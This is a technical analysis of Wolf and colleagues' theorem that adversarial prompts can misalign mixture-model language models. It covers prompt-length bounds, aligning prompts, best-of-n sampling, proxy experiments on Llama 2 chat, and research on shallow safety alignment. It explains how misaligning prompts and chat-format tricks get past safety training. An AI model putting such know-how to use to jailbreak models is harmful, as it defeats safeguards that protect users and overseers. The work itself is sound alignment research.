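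The comment also mentions a model that can ignore some of the sentences in its prompt. In a mixture, every sentence counts with its full log-ratio, however long ago it appeared and whoever wrote it. The framework treats the user's messages and the model's replies as one text, so an insult from the user is evidence about the character of the model's next reply, just as an insult from the model would be. But an assistant model might have learned to discount text that it attributes to the user. The objection doesn't settle whether such models update on context like a mixture, which is an empirical question.

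### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The discussion concerned the definitions in the preprint, which differs from the published paper in several respects. In April 2023, Wolf and colleagues required the divergence to exceed β after every prompt. The main change to the theorem's conditions is that the final version of June 2024 requires this only on average over text from P−.

A small change to the toy language shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose P+ is polite as before, except that it matches P− exactly in any text that opens with ten courtesies. After that opening the divergence is zero, so under the April 2023 definition the components are not distinguishable for any positive β. But P− opens with ten courtesies only about once in ten million texts, so the average divergence stays at almost exactly 1.36 nats and the components easily pass the 2024 test. The 2024 condition suits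 the theorem better, because the theorem's prompt comes from P− and texts that P− hardly ever produces don't affect the result.

Wolf and colleagues keep a stricter requirement for two further theorems, one about a fixed developer prompt placed before the user's text and one about conversations. Both require the components to be distinguishable after every text that ends with a badly behaved sentence. The preprint's versions also capped how far any new text could shift the log-ratio. The final version instead limits the log-ratio's average and variance, which allows an occasional sentence that is far more typical of one component.

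These revisions do not change the mixture assumption or the condition on γ. In a footnote to the final version, Wolf and colleagues allow the divergence to decay towards zero as a power of the prompt's length, but they do not relax the mixture assumption in a comparable way. Under either set of definitions, a model that ignores its prompt does not meet the assumptions, and neither does one that keeps switching back and forth between characters.

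The wording changed more than the mathematics in this respect. In the 2023 introduction, Wolf and colleagues say that any alignment process that leaves undesired behavior with a small nonzero share of the probability is unsafe against adversarial prompts. In the 2024 introduction, they make the same statement "under our main assumption" and name the assumption. Shah had complained that the abstract gave no hint of any assumptions. Wolf and colleagues give a hint in the published abstract with the phrase "within the limits of this framework", but readers have to open the paper to learn what the limits are. The abstract's next sentence, about any alignment process that doesn't remove a behavior altogether, has no qualifier of its own.

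### The replies in the paper's appendix

In an appendix on limitations, Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture assumption partly by repeating their argument from the sources of the training text. This argument shows that a model can be split into components, which is compatible with the objection. The model that ignores its prompt can also be split, most simply into two identical halves, but neither half is persistently bad.

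Their other argument, that a mixture over whole texts captures how strongly real models depend on context, is more convincing. It gives good reason to dismiss the prompt-ignoring model, which is clearly unlike a real language model, but not the switching models, whose responses also depend on context. With one insult in the prompt, the slow-switching model and the mixture have the same average score to two decimal places.

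The appendix also addresses the lack of access to the true P−. Wolf and colleagues reply that a proxy component is enough in practice, because prompts drawn from one misalign real models within a few sentences. This result is again evidence against a model that ignores its prompt, but a model that switches slowly could also be misaligned by four insults. Success with short prompts is therefore compatible with both the mixture assumption and slow switching, even if the proxy is good.

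Another reply is to use paragraphs instead of sentences, with different values of α and β, as Wolf and colleagues suggest. This makes the behavior score more realistic but does not fix the problem with the mixture assumption. If we group the 100 independent sentences into ten paragraphs, and count a paragraph as bad when all ten of its sentences are bad, α is still 10⁻²⁰⁰ and β rises to about 46 nats per paragraph. The formula then gives a length of 10.1 paragraphs, but the window holds only ten.

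In their discussion, Wolf and colleagues call the decomposition "one simple, analyzable choice" for modeling the personas in a language model, and they invite more realistic ones. A hidden Markov model is an obvious candidate because it keeps the idea that a prompt reveals a character but lets that character change.

One of Wolf and colleagues' own results suggests how to tell the mixture from the slow-switching model. They argue in the preprint that realigning a misaligned model takes an amount of text comparable to the prompt that misaligned it. In the toy mixture, it takes 25 courtesies to outweigh 20 insults and 136 to outweigh 100. In the slow-switching model, two courtesies return the average score to about 0.5, however many insults came before them.

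## How prompt length depends on prior weight and distinguishability

If a model contains a suitable ill-behaved component P−, the theorem guarantees that a misaligning prompt exists. The proof is short and shows which assumptions the prompt's existence depends on and which affect only its length.

### The proof in three steps

The first step adds up evidence. Let s be a text of n sentences. Under each component, the probability of s is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the sentences before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

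log(P−(s)/P+(s)) = sum over k = 1, …, n of log(P−(sentence k | earlier sentences)/P+(sentence k | earlier sentences))

Now average both sides over texts from P−. Each term on the right becomes the KL divergence between the components' next-sentence distributions, averaged over the preceding text. By the definition of distinguishability this exceeds β, so the whole sum exceeds nβ on average. The texts can't all fall below their own average, so at least one n-sentence text s has

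P−(s)/P+(s) > e^(nβ).

Wolf and colleagues could have built this text one sentence at a time under the preprint's stricter condition. The 2024 condition concerns only averages, so they had to choose the text as a whole.

The second step uses s as the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weight of P+ after the prompt is

(1 − α)P+(s)/(αP−(s) + (1 − α)P+(s)) < (1/α) × P+(s)/P−(s) < e^(−nβ)/α.

The weight of P+ therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of sentences, and P− takes up the rest.

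The third step turns weights into behavior. After the prompt, the model's average score is the weighted average of the two components' scores. P− scores at most γ, and P+ can score at most 2 more than P−, since scores run from −1 to +1. The model's score is therefore below

γ + 2e^(−nβ)/α.

This is at most γ + ε once n reaches (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 2). Wolf and colleagues use a margin of ε/2, so their formula has log 4 instead of log 2, which adds about a seventh of a sentence at β = 5.

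The formula gives seven sentences in the toy language, although four insults are enough, because the proof's estimates are generous. Two of the three extra sentences arise because the proof counts only 1.36 nats of evidence per sentence, the average for text from P−, while an insult provides 2.08. The third arises because the proof uses half the margin as its target and allows for a gap of 2 between the components' scores, when the actual gap is 1.4.

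### What the formula gives

From experiments with proxy components, Wolf and colleagues suggest that log 1/α may lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. The prior weight would then be between about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives these lengths:

| | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| log 1/α = 18 | 4.3, so 5 sentences | 1.1, so 2 sentences |
| log 1/α = 30 | 6.7, so 7 sentences | 1.7, so 2 sentences |

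Making the component ten times rarer adds 2.3/β sentences to the required prompt, which is about half a sentence at β = 5 and about a ninth of a sentence at β = 20. Requiring a margin ten times smaller adds the same number, because α and ε enter the formula in the same way.

For the guaranteed length to reach 1,000 sentences at β = 20, α would have to be near 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁴. No source of training text has so small a share, since even one document in a trillion is 10⁻¹² of the total. But α can be this small if the model's probability for bad text falls further below P−'s with every sentence, as in the earlier example of a model that ignores its prompt.

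The change in behavior is also abrupt. With log 1/α = 30 and exactly 5 nats of evidence per sentence, the posterior weight of P− is 0.7 percent after five sentences, 50 percent after six, and 99.3 percent after seven. Someone who tested this model with increasingly long bad prompts and stopped at five sentences would see almost no change in its behavior.

A difference in β can outweigh a large difference in α. In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues point out that of two models, the one with the rarer bad component can still have the shorter guaranteed prompt. Ignoring the terms in ε, this happens when its β exceeds the other model's by a larger factor than its log 1/α does. In the table, the component with log 1/α = 30 and β = 20 is about 160,000 times rarer than the one with log 1/α = 18 and β = 5, yet its guaranteed prompt is less than half as long.

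The preprint applies the same reasoning to personas within one model. A villain that the model has learned in detail may have a tiny prior weight but a large β, so getting the model to imitate the villain may take less text than eliciting bad behavior in general. Singling out one persona among many takes extra text, because the prompt has to favor it over all the others at once. In the preprint's bound, this extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of personas.

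### When the evidence fades

The formula assumes that each sentence adds more than β nats of evidence on average, however long the text is. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues allow the divergence to fall as β/|s|^η, where |s| is the number of sentences so far and η is at least 0 but below 1. The total evidence grows without limit even then, so the proof still holds with a longer prompt.

The increase in prompt length depends heavily on η. The table is for the case where sentence k adds exactly β/k^η nats, with log 1/α = 30, β = 5 and ε = 0.1. The prompt must then supply 30 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 33.7 nats. The last three rows are outside the range the appendix covers.

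| η | Sentences needed | Total evidence in an endless text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 17 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 122 | unlimited |
| 1 | 474 | unlimited |
| 1.1 | about 14,100 | 52.9 nats |
| 2 | no guarantee | 8.2 nats |

*New arithmetic based on the theorem's argument; the paper contains no such table.*

Fading also changes how the length depends on α. With η = 0.5, the total evidence grows like the square root of the number of sentences, so the length grows roughly with the square of log 1/α. With η = 1, the total evidence grows only like the logarithm of the number of sentences, so a tenfold cut in α multiplies the length by about 1.6 instead of adding half a sentence. The claim that prompt length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks therefore depends on β not fading, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge.

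With η = 2, the total never exceeds 8.2 nats, which is less than the required 33.7, so this argument gives no guarantee. The argument would still work for a component with a prior weight above about 1 percent.

The evidence fades because P+ comes to continue bad text just as P− does, so the fading does not show that the model is safe. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. Here it implies that the two components' average scores differ by at most the square root of twice the divergence. If sentence k adds 5/k² nats, the divergence for the 32nd sentence is 0.0049 nats on average. There is therefore a 31-sentence prompt from P− that brings the score of P+ to within 0.1 of that of P−. At that point the posterior weights no longer matter, since both components behave badly.

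By the same calculation, a prompt of 533 sentences is enough when η = 1.1, compared with about 14,100 in the table. The theorem's own argument gives the shorter prompt when evidence fades slowly, but if it fades quickly, the supposedly well-behaved component soon starts behaving badly too.

### An upper limit on the likelihood ratio

The existence part of the proof only needs the ratio P−(s)/P+(s) to have no upper limit across prompts, regardless of how quickly evidence accumulates. Distinguishability ensures this and also gives the rate needed to calculate the prompt length. Evidence that fades with η up to 1 also ensures that the ratio has no upper limit.

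If the ratio instead never exceeds some number K, the posterior weight of P− can never exceed

αK/(αK + 1 − α).

With α = 10⁻⁸ and K = 10⁶, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or just under 1 percent. The prior log-odds of P− are −18.4 nats, and a prompt can raise them by at most 13.8.

Limiting P−(s) to at most K times P+(s) for every string s does not protect the model. P+(s) is then always at least P−(s)/K, which means that P+ contains P− with a weight of at least 1/K. In the example, the well-behaved component contains a copy of the ill-behaved one, and the copy has a hundred times the weight of the original.

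Moving the copy into P− repairs the split and raises the weight of P− from 10⁻⁸ to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. If K was the smallest possible limit, the ratio of P− to what remains of P+ now has no upper limit, so the existence argument applies again and some prompt brings the whole model as close to P− as one likes. The original component then accounts for about 1 percent of the bad behavior, as the limit requires, and the copy for the other 99 percent.

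This repair works for any split, so in texts of unlimited length a misaligning prompt exists whenever the model contains P− with a positive weight and P− stays bad after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues' bound on prompt length requires the two components to keep a finite distance from each other. They write in their appendix that the existence of such prompts requires this too, but it does not. The theorem's "impossibility" therefore depends on the mixture assumption even more than the formal statement suggests.

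Prompt length still matters for a real model, because the prompt and response must fit in the context window. The repaired split may have a very small β, or its evidence may arrive only after a long delay, and the existence argument gives no estimate of how long the prompt must be to supply enough evidence.

### How many texts would work

Theorem 1 guarantees only that one suitable text exists, and it might be hard to find among all the texts that P− could produce. Theorem 5 extends the guarantee to most sufficiently long texts from P−, under a further condition that Wolf and colleagues call σ-similarity. This condition requires the variance of the log-ratio over n sentences to stay below nσ², whatever text came before. If the sentences were independent, σ² would limit the variance that each one contributes.

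The proof compares the average evidence with its spread. After n sentences the average exceeds nβ, while the standard deviation is below σ√n. The average grows faster than the spread, so very unlucky texts become rare. Using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far below its average, Wolf and colleagues show that a text from P− supplies at least half the expected evidence with probability 1 − δ. The prompt must be longer than both

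(2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ).

For agreeableness, the paper gives β = 20 and σ² = 50. With log 1/α = 30, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the first expression is 3.4 and the second is 5, so more than 90 percent of six-sentence texts from P− would misalign the model. According to the formula, raising the success rate to 99 percent would take 51 sentences.

Most of that increase comes from the method of proof. The inequality uses only the variance, so it must hold even for very uneven distributions. In the toy language, σ² is about 2.05. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 45 sentences, but a direct count shows that about 91 percent of nine-sentence texts from P− already bring the average score below −0.5.

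### Aligning prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Three further theorems cover common situations in which something counteracts the bad prompt. The first covers a preset aligning prompt, which a developer places before the user's text to encourage good behavior. Each sentence in the aligning prompt is evidence for P+, so the user has to add more bad text to cancel that evidence.

Theorem 2 limits this evidence with a quantity β′, an upper bound on the average KL divergence of P+ from P− per sentence. It also assumes σ-similarity, and that P− is always more likely than P+ to produce any given bad sentence. The required length then grows by

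(β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1,

where |s₀| is the length of the aligning prompt. The first term covers the average evidence for P+, and the second covers an aligning prompt that happens to be more convincing than average. The last sentence is there because the theorem requires the components to differ only after a bad sentence, so the user has to begin with one.

For agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues put β′ at 30. With δ = 0.1 and a β′/β ratio of 1.5, an aligning prompt of ten sentences then adds 15 + 3.5 + 1 = 19.5 sentences to the guaranteed prompt, which was at most two sentences long without it. Elsewhere in the paper they give a range of 2 to 3 for the ratio, and at 3 the addition would be 34.5 sentences.

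The theorem assumes that the aligning prompt is sampled at random from P+, and the probability 1 − δ is over that sampling. A prompt that a developer writes may be stronger evidence for P+ than a typical sample. The formula would then underestimate how much bad text the user needs for the guarantee.

In a conversation, the model's own replies play the part of the aligning prompt. A refusal becomes part of the context and makes further good behavior more likely. For a conversation with n replies of lengths |a₁|, …, |aₙ|, Theorem 3 adds, for each reply,

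(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ) + 1

sentences to the total that the user has to write. With the agreeableness values and δ = 0.1, five replies of four sentences each add 60 sentences. The user can spread the bad text over the whole conversation, so a limit on the length of each message does not necessarily rule out a guaranteed success.

The calculation assumes that the model's replies keep working against the user's attempt to misalign it. In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues note that once P− has most of the posterior weight, the replies will probably come from P− and help to misalign the model further. The user may then need much less text than the formula predicts.

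Theorem 4 concerns best-of-n sampling, where the system draws n responses and returns the one with the highest behavior score. One response from P+ can be enough to make the returned response good, so P− has to supply all n. If the posterior weight of P− is w, the probability of this is wⁿ. To keep wⁿ close to 1, the prompt has to make the weight of P+ about n times smaller than it would for a single response, which takes log n more nats. The theorem therefore adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt length. With n = 100 and β = 20, that is 0.23 of a sentence.

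However, the proof has a gap. Wolf and colleagues treat the selected response as an ordinary draw from P− whenever all n responses come from P−. But the system selects the best of the n responses, and a component with a bad average may still produce some good sentences. In the toy language, P− writes a courtesy one time in five. Ten draws from P− have an 89 percent chance of including at least one courtesy, so the selected response has an average score of about +0.79, far above γ = −0.6. P+ writes courtesies even more often, so no prompt can misalign this system, even though the toy language meets all the conditions of Theorem 1.

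The theorem as stated is therefore false, though the argument holds if every sentence that P− can produce scores γ or less. For components that sometimes behave well, best-of-n sampling can give much stronger protection than the formula implies.

### Why these lengths are not safety margins

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix on limitations that all these lengths are only upper bounds. Yet in the preprint they infer from the theorem that "limiting the interaction length can be used as a measure of safety", and in the published discussion they still suggest that limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory. If the formula gives seven sentences, a limit of six removes the guarantee that a misaligning prompt will fit, but one could still fit.

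A guardrail would need a lower bound, and one of the preprint's definitions comes close to providing one. Two distributions are c-similar if no sentence, in any context, changes the log-ratio by c or more. The log-odds of P− then rise by less than c per sentence, so a prompt needs more than

(1/c) × log((1 − α)/α)

sentences to make P− as probable as P+. In the toy language, where c is just above 2.08 and α is 0.01, this gives a minimum of three sentences.

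For the values that Wolf and colleagues suggest, the minimum prompt length would be too small to be useful. Since c must be larger than β, the minimum is at most two sentences when log 1/α = 30 and β = 20. The published version's limit on variance implies no useful minimum, because it allows a single rare sentence to supply most of the evidence needed.

Even a firm minimum prompt length would cover only attacks that work by raising the posterior weight of P−. The theorem sets no lower limit on the score of P+ after a prompt, and P+ is called "well-behaved" only because of how it compares with P− before any prompt. Some short, unusual text might make P+ respond badly while the posterior weight of P− stays close to zero. Showing that a model resists all prompts below a certain length would also require a limit on how badly P+ can behave.

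## Measured distinguishability, sentence by sentence

The values that Wolf and colleagues suggest for α, β, β′ and σ come from experiments on the Llama family, chiefly on Llama 2 13B chat, an assistant model that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned a copy of this model on bad statements, used the copy as a proxy for P−, and measured how far its text diverges from what the original would write. The results are mostly from this one early assistant model, and developers have since changed how they train such models.

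### How the proxy stands in for P−

Wolf and colleagues made the proxy with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights fixed. They took the training text from the dataset by Perez and colleagues, which they had also used for the clustering experiment. They trained on 450 of the 500 undesired statements for a behavior, joined in groups of three so that the proxy would keep up the behavior over longer texts. They used the chat model unchanged as P+ because it already behaved well.

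They then sampled prompts of various lengths from the proxy. After each prompt, the proxy generated 64 continuations of eight tokens each, and they averaged log(P−(continuation | prompt)/P+(continuation | prompt)) over these to estimate the KL divergence of P− from P+ after that prompt. They averaged these estimates over ten prompts at each length and plotted the averages against length. A line below this curve gives a possible β, and a line above it gives β′. For σ², they calculated the variance of the log-ratio over 30 texts from the proxy and drew a straight line above the curve of variance against length.

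| Behavior | β | β′ | σ² | σ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | about 10 | not stated | about 100 | about 1 |

The second row is partly reconstructed. Wolf and colleagues write that β is almost twice as large for agreeableness as for anti-immigration and that the "similarity" is about half as large. If "similarity" means σ², then σ/β for anti-immigration is about 1, which matches the upper end of the range they give.

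A divergence of 20 nats means that, on a geometric average, the proxy gives its own continuations about 500 million times the probability that the chat model gives them. The difference between the two behaviors also matters for the theorem that most long texts from P− misalign the model. With δ = 0.1, the theorem's variance term requires five sentences for agreeableness but 40 for anti-immigration.

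Sampling error is a minor problem for β. With σ² near 50, a single log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 7 nats, so the average of 64 log-ratios has a standard error of about 0.9 nats, and averaging over ten prompts reduces it further. The variance estimate is less certain, with a standard error of about a quarter of its value when it comes from 30 texts and the log-ratios are roughly normal.

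### What the 20 nats consist of

The framework defines β per sentence, but the experiment measured divergence over eight tokens. The divergence over a whole sentence is at least as large as the divergence over its beginning, so the estimate of 20 nats is a lower bound for any sentence longer than eight tokens.

The value of β′ is less certain. In the theorem on preset aligning prompts, β′ limits the divergence of P+ from P− over text from P+, because the aligning prompt is that kind of text. The experiment instead measured the divergence of P− from P+ over text from the proxy. Reversing the order can change the result, as it does in the toy language, so the measured 30 is not an estimate of the quantity in the theorem. The 19.5 extra sentences calculated earlier for a ten-sentence aligning prompt therefore have little empirical support. The same problem affects the theorem's σ².

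A large divergence can also arise without a difference in behavior. Suppose a proxy had memorized 450 rude statements and chose among them uniformly, so that each had a log-probability of −6.1. Another model might be just as rude in its own words, and give the first eight tokens of the memorized statements a total log-probability of −26.1 on average, or about −3.3 nats per token. If those openings all differ, the divergence would be at least 20 nats, even though both models always insult the reader.

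Under the theorem, evidence from wording counts just as evidence from behavior does, because both shift the posterior weight. But a component that the experimenter defines by particular wording is also rarer, so a narrow P− tends to have a small α along with its large β. A β measured on a narrow proxy is therefore weak evidence about a broad component such as "all rude text".

Fine-tuning another copy of the chat model on good statements in the same format, and measuring its divergence from the original, could separate the effect of wording from that of behavior. If that divergence were also near 20 nats, most of the measured β would reflect the format. Wolf and colleagues did train pairs of good and bad models, but they used them to check that fine-tuning had worked, by classifying each statement according to which model in the pair gave it the higher probability. Among the ten behaviors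 they list, accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 percent for models with 7 billion parameters and from 95 to 100 percent for models with 30 billion. These results show that fine-tuning produced pairs that can be used to distinguish good statements from bad ones, but not that an assistant model contains either model in the pair.

Another experiment comes closer to such a control. Wolf and colleagues repeated the measurement after giving both models a neutral passage followed by one bad sentence. Over the neutral part, the divergence was lower than in the main experiment. After the bad sentence, it rose back to about 20 nats. They conclude that bad sentences separate the two models, as their theorems on aligning prompts and conversations require. This makes it less likely that the models simply differ in style everywhere. However, the bad sentence may also have restored the kind of text on which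 the proxy had trained. The theorems also require the divergence after every text that ends in a bad sentence, but the experiment covers only a few examples.

The lower divergence over neutral text also raises a question about γ. The condition on γ requires P− to stay bad after neutral prompts as well as bad ones, but Wolf and colleagues report no behavior scores for the proxy after neutral text. If the proxy behaves well there, it fails this condition regardless of its β.

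The paper defends its use of a proxy by arguing that the proxy should resemble the true component if the model's training data resembled the fine-tuning data. This is some reason to expect a resemblance, but the fine-tuning data consists of statements that language models wrote for use in evaluations, and such text may have made up almost none of the original training data.

### The chat model approaches the proxy

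Another experiment on the same chat model tests the theorem's prediction that a model approaches P− as the prompt gets longer. Wolf and colleagues again fine-tuned a proxy on bad statements, sampled ten sequences from it, and measured the proxy's divergence from the chat model after each sentence. This time they treated the chat model as the whole mixture P instead of as P+.

For agreeableness, the divergence fell roughly in a straight line over the first three sentences and then stayed low. Wolf and colleagues compare this with an upper bound that they derive for a mixture:

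divergence of P− from P after n sentences < log(1 + e^(log(1/α) − βn)).

While βn is well below log(1/α), the right-hand side is close to log(1/α) − βn, a line that starts at log(1/α) and falls by β per sentence. They therefore took log(1/α) from the starting value and β from the slope. The fitted line reaches zero after log(1/α)/β = 3 sentences.

To see whether behavior changed as well, they took ten prompts from the proxy, each at least ten sentences long, and sampled 32 responses from the chat model after each sentence. They labeled each response good or bad by hand, judging only its first sentence. After one bad sentence, all the responses were still good. The share of good responses then fell along an S-shaped curve, with the change at around three sentences. A default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

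Each point on this curve rests on 320 responses, but the 32 responses to the same prompt are not independent. The standard error near the middle of the curve would be about 3 percentage points if they were independent, and about 16 if all responses to the same prompt agreed. The true error lies somewhere in between, so the data are enough to establish that the chat model turned bad but not to determine the shape of the curve. The paper describes no second rater, though judging whether a single sentence is disagreeable is easier than judging most kinds of harm.

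Wolf and colleagues point out that the fitted value of three sentences is similar to the length at which behavior actually changed. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because once the divergence from the proxy is close to zero, the chat model must write much the same text as the proxy and so behave about as badly, whether or not it is a mixture. The agreement shows that the hand ratings and the measured divergence are consistent with each other.

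The two experiments also give different values of β for the same behavior. If log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30, as Wolf and colleagues suggest, a ratio of 3 implies a β between 6 and 10. The direct measurement gave 20. However, the experiments used different text formats, so the proxies were not identical.

### Why the text format matters

In the direct measurement of β, line breaks separated the bad statements. The convergence experiment instead used the markers that open and close a user's turn in Llama 2's chat format, so the prompt looked like a series of messages.

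Wolf and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used line breaks in the direct measurement to keep the chat model "strong enough to resist misalignment", so that it could serve as P+. They used turn markers in the other experiment because that format does misalign the model. The same model thus serves as the well-behaved component in one experiment and as the whole mixture in the other, depending on how it responds to the format.

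This is hard to reconcile with one mixture that contains both proxies at a usable weight. If P contains P−, long texts from P− must bring P close to P−, so the chat model cannot stay 20 nats away from P− as the text grows. In another appendix, Wolf and colleagues cite the line-break pair as an example of β-distinguishable distributions and the turn-marker pair as an example of distributions that are not. By their theory, only the turn-marker pair behaves like a component and the mixture that contains it.

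The line-break experiment can still serve as an illustration. One could build an artificial model that selects either the proxy or the chat model at random and uses it to write the whole text. That model would be a mixture by construction, and β would be about 20 if the measured divergence persisted at every length. Wolf and colleagues describe the pair only as an approximation of a possible decomposition, which is consistent with treating the experiment as an illustration. But the result doesn't show that the actual chat model, Llama 2 13B chat, has such a component.

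Both results could hold for a single mixture if one component wrote bad text with turn markers and the component that writes it with line breaks had a tiny weight or none. The theorem requires only one suitable P−, so it could still apply. But the estimate of 20 nats would then be for the line-break proxy and the estimate of α for the turn-marker proxy. The calculation that gave a guaranteed prompt of less than two sentences put both into the length formula, so it would have combined numbers from different components.

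### A test that every true component must pass

One can check a proposed component against the model without knowing P+. The test and calculations below are original to this report.

The test starts from the earlier limit on the model's shortfall, which holds for every text if P− has weight α in the model:

log(P−(text)/P(text)) ≤ log(1/α).

Now average the left side over n-sentence texts from P−. As in the proof of the theorem, the log-ratio of the whole text is a sum of log-ratios for its sentences. Let dₖ be the average divergence of P− from the whole model P for the next sentence, after k sentences from P−. Then, for every n,

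d₀ + d₁ + … + dₙ₋₁ ≤ log(1/α).

The model's total divergence from any of its components is therefore limited, no matter how long the text is. With log(1/α) = 30, at most three sentences can each have a divergence of 10 nats or more. Over an unlimited text, the divergence per sentence must eventually stay close to zero, apart from increasingly rare exceptions. The inequality holds regardless of γ or how P+ behaves.

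In the line-break experiment, the whole model P is the chat model, and the measured divergence stayed at about 20 nats or more. If this holds for n sentences, α can be at most e^(−20n).

| Sentences with a divergence of 20 nats | Largest possible α | Guaranteed prompt length for ε = 0.1 and β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | at least 1.2 sentences |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | at least 2.2 sentences |
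| 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | at least 5.2 sentences |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | at least 10.2 sentences |

The total reaches 40 nats after two sentences, more than the 18 to 30 that Wolf and colleagues suggest for log(1/α). Their experiment covered prompts of various lengths, so the line-break proxy can't be a component of the chat model with a weight in the suggested range. Measuring only eight tokens doesn't weaken this conclusion if the sentences are at least that long, because whole sentences would add at least as much to the total.

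The last column shows the same pattern as the model that ignores its prompt. As long as the chat model stays far from the proxy, the prompt guaranteed to succeed is always slightly longer than the text that has already failed. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a longer text would succeed, but it gives no reason to expect this either.

### What the falling curve says about α

The turn-marker proxy does better on the test because its divergence from the chat model falls. But the sum of its divergences still implies a smaller α than Wolf and colleagues inferred. Suppose the divergence starts at L nats and falls linearly to zero over three sentences. Its values after zero, one, two and three sentences are then L, 2L/3, L/3 and 0, which sum to 2L. So log(1/α) must be at least 2L, while Wolf and colleagues took it to be L.

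If L is 18, the largest possible α is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If L is 30, it is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷ instead of 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. Any divergence that remains after three sentences lowers the limit further. A divergence of half a nat per sentence would hardly show on a plot with a scale of 20 or 30 nats, but over the next 20 sentences it adds 10 nats to the total.

Equating log(1/α) with L relies on a lemma about components that never produce the same sentence. For such components, the divergence starts at exactly log(1/α) and drops to zero after one sentence from P−, because that sentence rules out P+. Here the divergence declines over three sentences, so the lemma's assumption doesn't hold. Wolf and colleagues justify the assumption as an approximation because their proxy and the chat model differ by more than 20 nats per sentence. But the approximation works only if the evidence from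 one sentence is well above log(1/α), and 20 is not well above 18 to 30.

In the toy language, where the true α is 0.01 and log(1/α) is 4.61, one can see how far the starting value may mislead:

| Sentences from P− in the prompt | Average divergence of P− from the model, in nats | Total including this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 3.61 |
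| Limit for long prompts | 0 | 4.61 |

Taking the starting value of 1.31 nats as log(1/α) gives α = e^(−1.31), or 0.27, which is 27 times too large. The divergence summed over sentences does approach the correct log(1/α), because after a long text from P− the model's probability for that text is almost exactly α times P−'s. The slope underestimates how much the components differ. The divergence falls by about 0.27 nats per sentence over the first three sentences, while the components differ by 1.36 nats at every step. The starting value of 1.31 is much closer.

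The same interpretation may explain why the two experiments disagreed about β. If the turn-marker curve's starting value of 18 to 30 nats reflects the evidence in a single sentence, it is broadly consistent with the 20 nats from the line-break measurement, and the slope of 6 to 10 nats has no simple meaning. The correction affects prompt length much less than it affects α, because the length formula depends on log(1/α). If β stays the same, doubling log(1/α) at most doubles the guaranteed prompt length.

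The test can rule out a proxy but cannot prove that it is a component. It concerns an average over texts from P−, while a true component must satisfy the inequality for every text. An unmodified copy of the chat model would also pass, with a total divergence of zero, even though it is not ill-behaved. Using the test fully would require the divergence over whole sentences, for texts long enough to show whether the total levels off.

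### Divergence by token position

Research on safety training that does not use the framework also bears on whether the total levels off. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B with their pretrained counterparts. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards had failed. At each position in an answer, they measured the KL divergence of the chat model's next-token distribution from the pretrained model's.

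The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They think training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal, and the rest follows because a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. When they made the pretrained Llama model begin with one of several stock refusals, the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent.

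These measurements compare an aligned model with an unaligned one, not P− with P+, so they bear on α but provide no estimate of β. Suppose safety training makes the first token of a bad answer a thousand times less likely and leaves the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged. Every answer that begins with this token then becomes a thousand times less likely, so its log-probability is 6.9 nats lower under the aligned model than under the pretrained model, however long the answer is. If training instead halved the probability of each token in a bad answer, the difference would be 69 nats after 100 tokens and would keep growing.

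Shallow alignment therefore resembles what the theorem requires, since a bad component can keep a positive weight only if the shortfall levels off. It would make the mixture assumption more plausible for bad text within a single answer. But it doesn't supply a complete P−, because the pretrained model doesn't behave badly after every prompt. In the experiment with stock refusals, the model mostly behaved well after a refusal.

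The measured pattern is also less exact than the example. Qi and colleagues averaged over tokens that the aligned model would produce, while the shortfall depends on the tokens of the bad answer. A low divergence per token can also add up, since 0.1 nats per token is 30 nats over 300 tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for the pattern. They argue that once a refusal has started, a pretrained model already predicts the remaining tokens with confidence, so training on them produces only small gradients and barely changes the model. They show that if the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is below a constant times the square root of 2ε.

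Lyu and colleagues tested the premise on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then leveled off, but they describe values around 0.5, not near 1. At 0.5, ε is 0.5 and the square root of 2ε is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that later gradients are small. As they acknowledge, the measurements support the general idea but do not confirm the theorem's premise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimization concentrate gradients on early tokens, partly because these tokens influence all later predictions.

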